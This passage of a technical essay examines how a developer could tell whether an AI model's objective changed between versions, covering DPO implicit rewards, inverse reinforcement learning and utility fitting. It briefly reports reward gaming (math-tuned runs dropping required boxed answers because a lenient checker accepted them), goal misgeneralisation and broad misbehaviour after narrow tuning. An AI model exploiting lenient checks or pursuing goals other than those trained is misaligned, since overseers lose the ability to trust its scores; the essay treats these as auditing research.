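*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports that, in one set-up, two of three runs of Qwen3-4B stopped putting their final answers in a box during training on mathematics problems. The models were supposed to use boxes, but the program that checked the answers also accepted unboxed ones. The two runs' accuracy stayed high under this lenient check but was only 16.5% and 7.7% under a strict one. Comparing implicit rewards would show a large change of objective, even if the models were still trying to solve the problems in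 the same way.

A developer can allow for stylistic habits by merging answers that mean the same thing. Suppose the reference gives "Certainly, yes" and "Sure, yes" probabilities of 0.25 each and "No" a probability of 0.5. Version A gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while version B gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With beta at 1, the implicit reward for "Certainly, yes" is 0.69 in A and −0.22 in B. After the two kinds of yes are merged, both versions give yes 0.8 and no 0.2, compared with 0.5 each in the reference, so they have the same implicit reward. But the developer has to decide which answers mean the same thing, because the probabilities don't determine it. For example, a boxed answer and an unboxed one count as the same only if nobody needs the box.

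We could also allow rescaling, so that B counts as having the same objective as A if its implicit reward is c times A's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This adds one family of versions:

π_B(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · (π_A(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))ᶜ,

with the same positive c for all prompts. For example, c = 2 turns (0.8, 0.2) into (0.941, 0.059), because the odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1. The reward gap doubles from log 4 to log 16.

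This test is very lenient with one prompt and two answers, because any version that gives the first answer more than half the time is a rescaling of A. A second prompt makes it stricter. Suppose A gives (0.6, 0.4) on the second prompt, where the reference is also (0.5, 0.5). With c = 2, B would have to give (0.692, 0.308). If B gives (0.941, 0.059) on the first prompt but (0.6, 0.4) on the second, no single c fits both.

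As with the bonus for spread-out action probabilities, multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing beta by c. The added family therefore consists of the versions a developer could get from the same reward by choosing a different beta.

### Changing the reference model or beta

So far both versions have had the same reference model and beta. The table shows how the implicit reward gap between the first and second answers depends on these choices.

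| Tuned model | Reference model | Beta | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.39 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | −0.81 |
| (0.941, 0.059) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2.77 |
| (0.941, 0.059) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.39 |
| (0.941, 0.059) | (0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 1.39 |

The tuned model is the same in the first three rows, but its implicit reward favours the first answer, neither answer or the second, depending on the reference. With a reference of (0.9, 0.1), the implicit reward favours the second answer because tuning made that answer more likely, even though the model still gives the first answer 80% of the time. So the implicit reward describes the direction in which tuning moved a model, which may not match what the model usually does.

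Two versions that behave differently can also have the same implicit reward. If the developer halves beta from 1 to 0.5 and the model moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.941, 0.059), the reward gap stays at 1.39. Someone who assumed that beta was still 1 would calculate a gap of 2.77 and conclude that the reward had doubled. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced language models' stances on topics such as climate change during tuning, and found that a large beta produced very little drift and a smaller beta allowed more. Some of the drift between two versions may therefore come from the strength of the penalty, even if the human judgements are the same.

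The last row of the table represents a second round of tuning that uses the first tuned model as its reference. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) update the reference this way in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. If each round optimises the same reward gap of log 4 with beta at 1, the probability of the first answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.941 and then 0.985. Every round has the same implicit reward relative to its own reference, but the gap relative to the original reference grows from log 4 to log 16 to log 64. To measure the total change, a developer has to keep one fixed reference or add up the implicit rewards of all the rounds.

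Using the older version, A, as the reference for the newer one, B, gives the implicit reward beta · log(π_B/π_A), which would turn A into B through penalised tuning. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) similarly derives implicit reward scores from the differences in log probability between base models from two families, Llama and Gemma. These scores show the same patterns of bias as the reward models built on those base models. Gemma is not a tuned version of Llama, so the scores describe a difference between the two models rather than an objective that either was trained on.

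The formula gives an implicit reward for any pair of models that assign every answer a positive probability, however they were trained. The existence of an implicit reward is therefore no evidence that the model pursues anything, just as a bottle cap maximises some function without having a goal.

### Rewards for single tokens

DPO treats a whole answer as one action, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and there is no discounting. They show that the best model for the penalised problem satisfies

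beta · log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the highest penalised return available from text s onwards, and V is 0 once the answer is complete. The right-hand side is the reward with potential shaping, using V as the potential and a gamma of 1.

For example, suppose the model answers "Yes, please", "Yes, thanks" or "No", and that each word is one token. The table below shows the implicit rewards when beta is 1. Its last column shows an equivalent reward function that gives a reward only when the answer is complete.

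| Token | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Implicit reward | Reward paid only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0 |
| please, after Yes | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| thanks, after Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| No | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 | −0.92 |

Each answer has the same total reward in both columns. Shaping with a potential of 0.47 after "Yes" converts one column into the other. So the probabilities determine an answer's total reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, but how that total is split among the tokens depends on the choice of potential.

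A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues show that the logits can be read as the Q-values of the penalised problem for some reward function. Adding the same number to every logit at one point in the text changes the Q-values and the rewards they imply but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this number plays the same role as the potential.

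The token-level definition of equivalence allows any potential shaping, so it is broader than a definition that allows only shifts depending on the prompt. Different versions still aren't equivalent under it. Suppose the token rewards of A and B differ by Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is 0 for every complete answer. Over a whole answer, these differences sum to −Φ(x), which depends only on the prompt x, so A and B are identical by the earlier argument.

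Without the condition on complete answers, all objectives would count as equivalent. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so we could set Φ for each text to the total reward collected in reaching it. Every reward function would then be a form of potential shaping.

Token rewards can still be informative. Rafailov and colleagues tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary on offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The implicit rewards changed at the altered tokens and barely changed elsewhere, although the training data had only compared whole summaries. These few examples illustrate the effect but don't measure it. A related method trains a model on whether whole answers are correct, then uses its implicit rewards to score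 unfinished ones. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that these scores may be unreliable because the training fits only the total for the complete answer.

### Whether implicit rewards generalise

An implicit reward that describes a goal should rank new answers sensibly, including answers that express the same idea in different words. Researchers test this by checking how often the implicit reward gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. They compare it with an explicit reward model, which uses the same network but calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the answer instead of from token probabilities.

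In an early comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) used three models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out data from the same dataset and on five others. The two kinds performed about equally on the same dataset, where the explicit model did better in 52% of experiments, but the explicit model did better in over 90% of experiments on the other datasets. Across five settings, the implicit models lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most when the data changed.

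*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes a gap of this size to how training shifts probability between tokens, though there could be other causes. Raising the probability of "Yes" at some point in an answer lowers the probability of other tokens, including "Sure". Training can therefore lower the implicit reward of an answer that means the same as a preferred one. The paper proves that in a simplified setting, with one-token answers and fixed internal representations, an implicit reward model never does better than chance on tokens it hasn't seen, however long it trains. An explicit reward model can succeed on those tokens if its representations place similar answers close together.

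They tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed 100% accurate, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit models had learned to prefer certain wordings of agreement, and on other wordings they preferred disagreement.

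Realistic data produced less extreme results. The table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback (general conversations) or RewardMATH (mathematics problems).

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | the same answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
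| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | conversations and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse than the explicit models when the wording changed but the kind of task stayed the same, and as well or better when the subject changed. They had evidently learned something beyond surface wording, though Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit models sometimes generalise better.

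A model's implicit reward can identify correct answers that the model almost never produces. In another experiment, they trained Pythia-1B to tell whether a route through a network of points visits each point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward ranked correct routes above incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, yet the model didn't produce a single correct route. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of an answer's probability after tuning to its probability before. If tuning raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to four in a billion, its implicit reward rises by log 4, but the model will still almost never give it.

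A developer who finds that an answer's implicit reward has changed between versions should repeat the calculation with several paraphrases of the answer. If their rewards change in different directions, the original change is probably due to the answer's wording.

### The same human preferences, different implicit rewards

The formula for the implicit reward assumes that the network can produce any set of probabilities. Real networks cannot, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest implicit reward that the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the training data.

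In the example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The network has a single parameter θ, and it gives the answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Before tuning, θ is 0, so all three are equally likely and the average true reward is 1. The table shows two extreme cases with beta at 1.

| Pair that makes up nearly all the data | Probabilities after tuning | Implicit reward, up to a constant | Average true reward |
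|---|---|---|---|
| first and third answers | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.85 |
| first and second answers | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.20 |

In the first case, people mostly compare the first answer with the third and prefer the first. The network can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's, and the second is the best of the three. The tuned model therefore scores lower on the true reward than the original, even with unlimited data. With enough comparisons of every pair, a network without this restriction would recover the true rewards in both cases.

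The implicit rewards of two versions can rank a pair of answers in opposite orders even if the people who judged the training data had identical preferences. The difference in behaviour is real, but a developer would be wrong to attribute it to a change in what people wanted.

Limited networks also make more reward functions equivalent as training targets. In the example, when beta is large, the result of RLHF with an accurate reward model depends only on the difference between the first two rewards, so (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) lead to nearly the same tuned model. Gopalan and colleagues show that each of these larger classes still corresponds to one tuned model, so two versions that behave differently don't become equivalent.

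Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables during training to account for the part of the reward that the network can't represent. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model scored 25.4% before tuning, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

### Where implicit rewards are useful

Implicit rewards can be useful without describing a stable goal. Chen and colleagues use them to improve a model without new human judgements. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and they pair the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. They then run another round of DPO on these pairs, mixed with some of the original human data. After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for one model and from 18.2% to 27.6% for another.

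On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 69.8% of the time. An explicit reward model trained on the same data agreed 62.4% of the time, and one trained on about nine times as much data agreed 65.6%. This result seems to conflict with those on changed data, but here the implicit reward scored only answers in the model's own style.

The implicit reward also had a strong bias towards longer answers. The answers that scored highest averaged 1,031 characters longer than those that scored lowest, until Chen and colleagues subtracted a small penalty per character. They saw no further improvement after three rounds.

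Implicit rewards are easier to interpret within a single training run, where the reference model and beta stay fixed. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) tracks them across 14 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. It separates clean human labels from labels that other AI models confirmed to be wrong. The table shows the implicit rewards near the end of training.

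| Type of label | Answer labelled better | Answer labelled worse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.86 | −1.57 | 0.71 |
| Confirmed wrong | −1.22 | −1.00 | −0.22 |

Where the labels were wrong, the model favoured the answer marked as rejected. It had apparently learned a pattern from the rest of the data, and that pattern outweighed the wrong labels. This is some evidence that implicit rewards can generalise.

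All four rewards in the table are negative, but this doesn't mean that the model learned to treat every answer as bad. Rafailov and colleagues explain in the token-level paper that the average implicit reward over the reference model's answers is minus beta times a KL divergence, so it has to fall as the model moves away from the reference. In the two-answer example, the average of 0.47 and −0.92 is −0.22. Developers often train the reference on the preferred answers, and the implicit rewards of those answers then tend to fall too. The gap between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt is therefore more informative for comparing checkpoints than either reward alone.

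The choice of answers to score can also hide a change. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer factual questions correctly. They prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that replaces one bias with another, even if the true reward of every test answer is known. Adding answers from the newly trained model and tracking features other than the one being corrected makes the distinction possible. A developer who compares two versions should likewise calculate implicit rewards on answers sampled from both, because the newer version may often give answers that the older one almost never gave.

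## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

An implicit reward depends on a choice of reference model. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a more general way to construct a reward function for a network that doesn't contain one. It searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A developer could apply IRL to a policy network before and after an update, then measure the distance between the two recovered functions with EPIC or STARC.

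Comparing the reward functions used in training would be simpler, but a network may not pursue the reward that trained it, as Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example illustrates. Later evidence also suggests this. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 finding that tuning a language model on a narrow task can cause broad misbehaviour outside that task, which the model wasn't tuned to produce.

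### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Any policy is optimal for some reward function. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a utility function that is 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. A constant reward also fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

These two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about whether an update changes the objective. If the reward is for following the policy, like the function that a bottle cap maximises, every change in behaviour is a change of objective, but if the reward is constant, no change in behaviour is.

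In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who first set out the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem formally, proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a constant reward, but not a reward for following the observed policy. Letting the reward depend only on a few features, such as the destination, can rule that out too, but the result then depends on which features the developer picked.

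### Planners and rewards

All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

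Every reward function is then compatible with every policy, because some planner connects them. In the two-route world, where the rewards for the direct road and the two legs of the halfway route are 1, 0 and 1.5, at least four pairs explain an agent that takes the halfway route:

| Planner | Rewards: direct road, first leg, second leg |
|---|---|
| maximises the return | 1, 0, 1.5 |
| minimises the return | −1, 0, −1.5 |
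| takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward | 0, 1, 1 |
| takes the halfway route whatever the rewards are | 0, 0, 0 |

The maximiser and the minimiser behave identically in every environment, since reversing both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged. The difference between them is still more than notation for anyone who acts on the recovered reward. If the agent really has the first row's rewards, an assistant that tried to raise the second row's rewards would work against it.

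When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function outputs the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the last two rows of the table need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so pairs like these are always close to the minimum. The minimiser differs from the maximiser by two minus signs, so simplicity is no help in choosing between them either.

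For people, they argue, the intended pair is much more complicated than this minimum. It would have to specify the size of every bias and account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture that they support with examples. It may not hold for a program that plans well, because "maximise this reward" could be the shortest description of its policy. Even then, the intended pair would be only as simple as its negative.

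### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. People must already share some of them, since they constantly judge what others want and often agree.

IRL researchers usually assume that the agent is optimal or, like the Boltzmann-rational agent, makes random mistakes, which rules out the minimiser. Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, inferring the planner and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that this attempt ran into significant practical difficulties.

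Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows the whole policy. Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem either, because their answers are also behaviour, and changing the order of the questions can change what people say about their values. A developer may have other evidence about an AI system. If a planning program keeps its rewards in one file and its search procedure in another, the developer can read both to find out which row of the table is correct. In a neural network, the developer would first have to find the parts that play these roles, if there are any.

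This evidence matters when behaviour changes. If the agent switches to the direct road after an update, the update may have flipped the sign of the rewards or reversed the search procedure. Only the first changes the objective, but both have the same effect on every choice.

### What each kind of data reveals

Once we assume a planner, the remaining ambiguity about the reward function depends on the kind of data. Skalse and colleagues work out what ambiguity would remain in a fixed environment with unlimited data of each kind. The table assumes that the observer knows the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the amount of noise.

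| Data | Changes to the reward function that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Every best action in every state | any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Recorded journeys of an optimal agent | the same, plus almost any change in states the agent never visits |
| Action probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational agent | potential shaping and successor redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of events | shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to unreachable steps |
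| Noisy comparisons of courses of events of any length | changes to impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of courses of events of any length | at least positive scaling and changes to impossible steps, and sometimes more |

A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more about a reward function than one who never does. Suppose someone compares the second leg of the halfway route, which has a reward of 1.5, with doing nothing, which has a return of 0. An error-free judge always prefers the second leg, but would also always prefer it if its reward were 0.1. A noisy judge with beta at 1 prefers it 82% of the time, and only a reward of 1.5 produces that percentage. This inference depends on the noise having the assumed form. When actions have uncertain results, error-free comparisons may not even determine the best policy, for the same reason that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine choices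 between lotteries.

Combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out reward functions that the other allows. But most kinds leave similar ambiguity in a fixed environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments.

For example, the first section described a second reward function for the two-route world, with rewards of 1, 1.2 and 0.5, that ranks policies exactly as the original does. Suppose the second leg succeeds only with probability q, and a failed attempt earns nothing. Under the original function, the halfway route is worth 1.35q, so the agent switches to the direct road when q falls below 0.74. Under the second function, the first leg alone is worth 1.2, so the agent never switches. An observer can therefore tell the two functions apart by gradually lowering q, much as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem uses probabilities to measure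 utilities.

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh shows that watching an optimal agent under all possible transition probabilities would leave only the reward function's scale and an added constant unknown. A developer may not need to identify the reward this precisely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the observed environments' tables of transition probabilities are linearly independent, the recovered reward will work in new environments even though the data don't fully identify it.

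### When the model of behaviour is wrong

These results assume that the observer has the right model of how the agent chooses. Skalse and Abate find that inference based on perfect optimality is not robust to any error in that assumption. Suppose an agent takes the halfway route 95 times and the direct road 5 times by mistake. An observer who assumes that every action is optimal must conclude that the two routes are equally good.

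The Boltzmann model tolerates more error, since it still recovers a reward function with the right optimal policies if the real agent has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often. But it guarantees the right ranking of all policies only if the real agent is also Boltzmann-rational and the observer is wrong about nothing except the value of beta. No standard model guarantees even the right optimal policies if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities.

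For example, suppose an agent can choose A, B or C, with rewards of 0.92, 0.41 and 0. A Boltzmann-rational agent with beta at 1 would choose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. But this agent overlooks B half the time and then chooses between A and C, so it chooses them 61%, 15% and 24% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the oversight infers rewards of 0.92, −0.48 and 0, which correctly rank A first but wrongly rank B below C. If A becomes unavailable, an assistant acting on the inferred rewards will choose C, even though the agent prefers B.

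If the observer's model of human behaviour is wrong, more data would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Skalse and Abate describe 2021 experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that a more accurate model reduces them.

### Comparing estimates from two dates

A developer who applies the same method in January and June can infer that the objective changed when it didn't, or miss a real change. The table continues the example with two possible June versions. The developer assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent throughout.

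| Version | True rewards for A, B, C | How often it overlooks B | Choices | Inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.92, 0.41, 0 | half the time | 61%, 15%, 24% | 0.92, −0.48, 0 |
| June, better attention | 0.92, 0.41, 0 | never | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.92, 0.41, 0 |
| June, better attention and new rewards | 0.92, −0.48, 0 | never | 61%, 15%, 24% | 0.92, −0.48, 0 |

An update that only improves the agent's attention changes the reward estimates but not the objective. If the update also changes the rewards, the estimates can stay the same even though the objective has changed. A change in beliefs can mislead the developer in the same way, because it can offset a change in utilities and leave behaviour the same.

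Even a correct Boltzmann model adds little if the developer compares the two versions in only one environment. With beta fixed, comparing the recovered rewards amounts to comparing the action probabilities, as with implicit rewards.

A recovered reward is more useful for predicting behaviour in new environments than in those used to infer it. Suppose a developer infers a reward from an agent's behaviour in January, then tests it in new environments. If it predicts the agent's June choices there as well as its January choices, that is some evidence that the objective is stable. If it fails only on the June choices, something has changed, but it may be the planner or the agent's beliefs rather than the objective. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the role of beliefs. It examines which actions an AI system might take in a changed environment when observers are uncertain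 about its internal model of the world.

### Agents that are still learning

While an agent is still learning, its planner keeps changing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can still predict the agent's best action in the long run if the agent's reward function stays fixed and its average loss shrinks to zero. The observer assumes that the agent's latest action has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward lost by following these predictions is at most 1 more than the learner's own total loss.

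One proof that no observer can always recover the full reward function uses an agent that takes the same action every time. Its behaviour fits both a reward for that action alone and a constant reward. Further observation can't distinguish the two, because the agent never does anything else.

The observer can do better with a learner that chooses like a Boltzmann-rational agent, using estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. Such a learner keeps taking worse actions occasionally, and how often it does so reveals how much worse it considers them. The observer records how often the learner has taken each action so far, then calculates

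inferred reward of an action = (log of its share − average log share of all actions) / beta,

up to a constant. If the learner's own errors shrink quickly enough, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero.

This method would miss a change of objective because it averages over the whole record. Suppose an agent with a beta of 1 chooses A over B 80% of the time for 1,000 choices, then B over A 80% of the time for the next 1,000. Over the full record, it chooses each action 50% of the time, so the inferred rewards are equal. Analysing the halves separately gives a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of A in the first half and in favour of B in the second.

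The separate estimates don't show whether the agent changed its objective or learned more about the options. Learning is unlikely here because the agent had tried B about 200 times before the switch and should have known what it was worth. If it had tried B only twice, learning would be much more plausible.

### Rewards recovered from language models

Researchers have tested IRL on language models by tuning a model with a known reward, recovering a reward from its answers, and comparing the two. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Insights from the Inverse*. They tuned two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, then looked for a reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a wide margin. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy.

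They then used the recovered rewards to tune new models. On a set of test prompts, the smaller model had a 12.4% chance of a toxic answer before tuning, 6.7% after tuning with the original reward and 6.2% after tuning with the recovered one. But the text they used to recover the reward was already labelled toxic or non-toxic, so part of this success may come from the labels rather than the tuned model's behaviour.

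The recovered reward was also far from unique. A single run on the smaller model produced 60 candidate reward functions, one from each pass through the data. Eight of them separated toxic from non-toxic text about equally well but gave quite different scores, with some mainly penalising toxicity and others mainly rewarding its absence. A developer who recovered a reward function twice, months apart, could therefore find a difference this large even if the model had not changed.

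Bou and colleagues therefore infer a probability distribution over reward functions. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, and they update the distribution in rounds as they compare more answers from the tuned and untuned models. They treat a narrowing distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is decreasing. But under their assumptions, every comparison narrows the distribution, even one that contradicts the others. If answers from a January version of the model implied a positive weight for a feature and answers from a June version implied a negative one, combining them could produce a narrow distribution around zero. To detect a change, a developer should infer a separate distribution for each version and check whether the two overlap.

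In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed accuracy figures. They tuned Llama-2-7B with five different reward models. For each prompt, they took one answer from the tuned model and four from the untuned one, and trained a separate network to pick out the tuned model's answer. The network's score serves as the recovered reward. It ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the original reward 84–88% of the time, and the rank correlation between the two rewards was 0.81–0.89.

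They also tuned a fresh copy of the model with the recovered reward and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of the original tuned model. A win rate of 50% would mean the two models were equally good.

| Method of reproducing the tuned model | Win rate against it |
|---|---|
| No tuning | 18.2% |
| Imitating its answers | 38.5% |
| Tuning with the recovered reward | 48.1% |
| DPO, treating its answers as preferred | 49.6% |

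The recovered reward captured much more of the tuned model's behaviour than imitation did. But DPO reproduced that behaviour slightly better without a separate reward function, so reproducing the behaviour well is weak evidence that the recovered reward is the model's goal. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) recovers rewards for individual tokens from models trained only to copy example answers, so a reward function can be recovered even when training used none.

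All the accuracy figures measure agreement with the training reward. A low score could therefore mean that the method failed to recover the model's objective, or that it correctly recovered an objective different from the intended one. In one of Joselowitz and colleagues' experiments, the reward recovered from a badly tuned model was about 50% accurate, no better than chance. They attribute this to the tuning, but the accuracy figure alone doesn't rule out a failure of the method.

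Beigi and colleagues divide their recovered reward into features, which can make it easier to interpret than a distance. For a model biased towards long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, including needless repetition and unnecessary caveats. A developer could check whether such features gain weight after an update. But finding these features takes roughly 100 to 500 known examples of the bad behaviour, so the method is less suited to problems nobody has anticipated.

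The same procedure could compare successive versions directly by replacing the untuned model with last month's. As with implicit rewards, the recovered function would describe what the update encouraged, not the new model's whole objective. The developer would also need a control in which all five answers come from last month's model. The network should then pick the designated answer about 20% of the time on new prompts. If it does no better when the designated answer comes from the new version, the developer has found no difference between the versions on those prompts.

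## Fitting a utility function to a language model's choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective from ordinary behaviour. A developer can also ask a language model directly which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and fit the utility function that best predicts the answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this for 23 models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). Their 500 outcomes range from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty.

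Each question presents two outcomes as options A and B, and the model must reply with one letter. Models sometimes favour a letter regardless of which outcome it labels, so the researchers asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order. The share of the 20 answers that favour an outcome estimates the probability that the model will choose it.

### Random-utility models

GARP tests whether some utility function fits a set of budget choices exactly. A random-utility model allows for inconsistency by assuming that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

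Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the gap between the means equals the denominator, for example, x wins 84% of the time.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the fit used 8,965 of them. The procedure chose the first pairs at random, then favoured pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few questions. Mazeika and colleagues then tested the fitted means on randomly chosen held-out pairs. The means predicted GPT-4o's usual choice 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. More capable models generally had higher accuracy, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes contained a preference cycle.

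The researchers also asked about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each gamble as if it were another outcome, then compared that utility with the average utility of the gamble's prizes. The two were closer in more capable models. The comparison matters for the affine rule because the Thurstonian model infers the size of the gaps between utilities from how often the answers vary, while the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives it from choices between gambles. The fitted means can serve as utilities in the theorem's sense only if the two methods agree.

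More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training text. If separately trained models can have similar utilities, a high correlation between two versions of one model is weak evidence that an update changed nothing.

### Applying the affine rule to two fits

The predicted probabilities stay the same when every mean is shifted by the same number, or when every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive number. The zero point and unit are therefore arbitrary, and a fit needs a convention to fix them. One convention sets the denominator in the formula to 1 for every pair. This makes the amount of noise the unit, so a version of the model that answers more consistently gets utilities that are further apart.

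The table uses this convention for three outcomes, with the utility of C set to 0.

| Version | A over B | B over C | A over C | Fitted utilities of A, B, C | Rescaled from 0 to 1 | Correlation with January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 66% | 73% | 84% | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1 |
| June, more consistent | 79% | 88% | 98% | 2, 1.2, 0 | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1 |
| June, B worth less | 90% | 76% | 98% | 2, 0.72, 0 | 1, 0.36, 0 | 0.96 |

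The June version is more consistent and its utilities are twice as large, but by the affine rule it has the same objective as the January version. As with a Boltzmann-rational agent's beta, we can't tell from the answers whether the noise halved or every utility doubled. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) gives this kind of consistency its own parameter and studies when choices can identify it.

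If the developer rescales the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, an error in either of those utilities shifts all the others. With hundreds of outcomes, subtracting the mean utility and dividing by the standard deviation is safer. Correlation does both automatically. Cosine similarity, which Mazeika and colleagues used to compare models, is unaffected by the choice of unit but depends on the zero point. For example, the utilities (11, 10.6, 10) and (10, 10.4, 11) express exactly opposite preferences, yet their cosine similarity is 0.997. Cosine similarity equals the correlation only if both sets of utilities average zero.

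The correlation can also stay high when the utility of one outcome changes a lot. Suppose that one of 500 outcomes falls from three standard deviations above the mean to three below, and nothing else changes. The correlation between the old and new utilities is still about 0.96. A ratio of differences is a better check on a particular trade-off. In the table, (A − B)/(A − C) is 0.4 for the January version and the more consistent June version, and 0.64 for the other June version.

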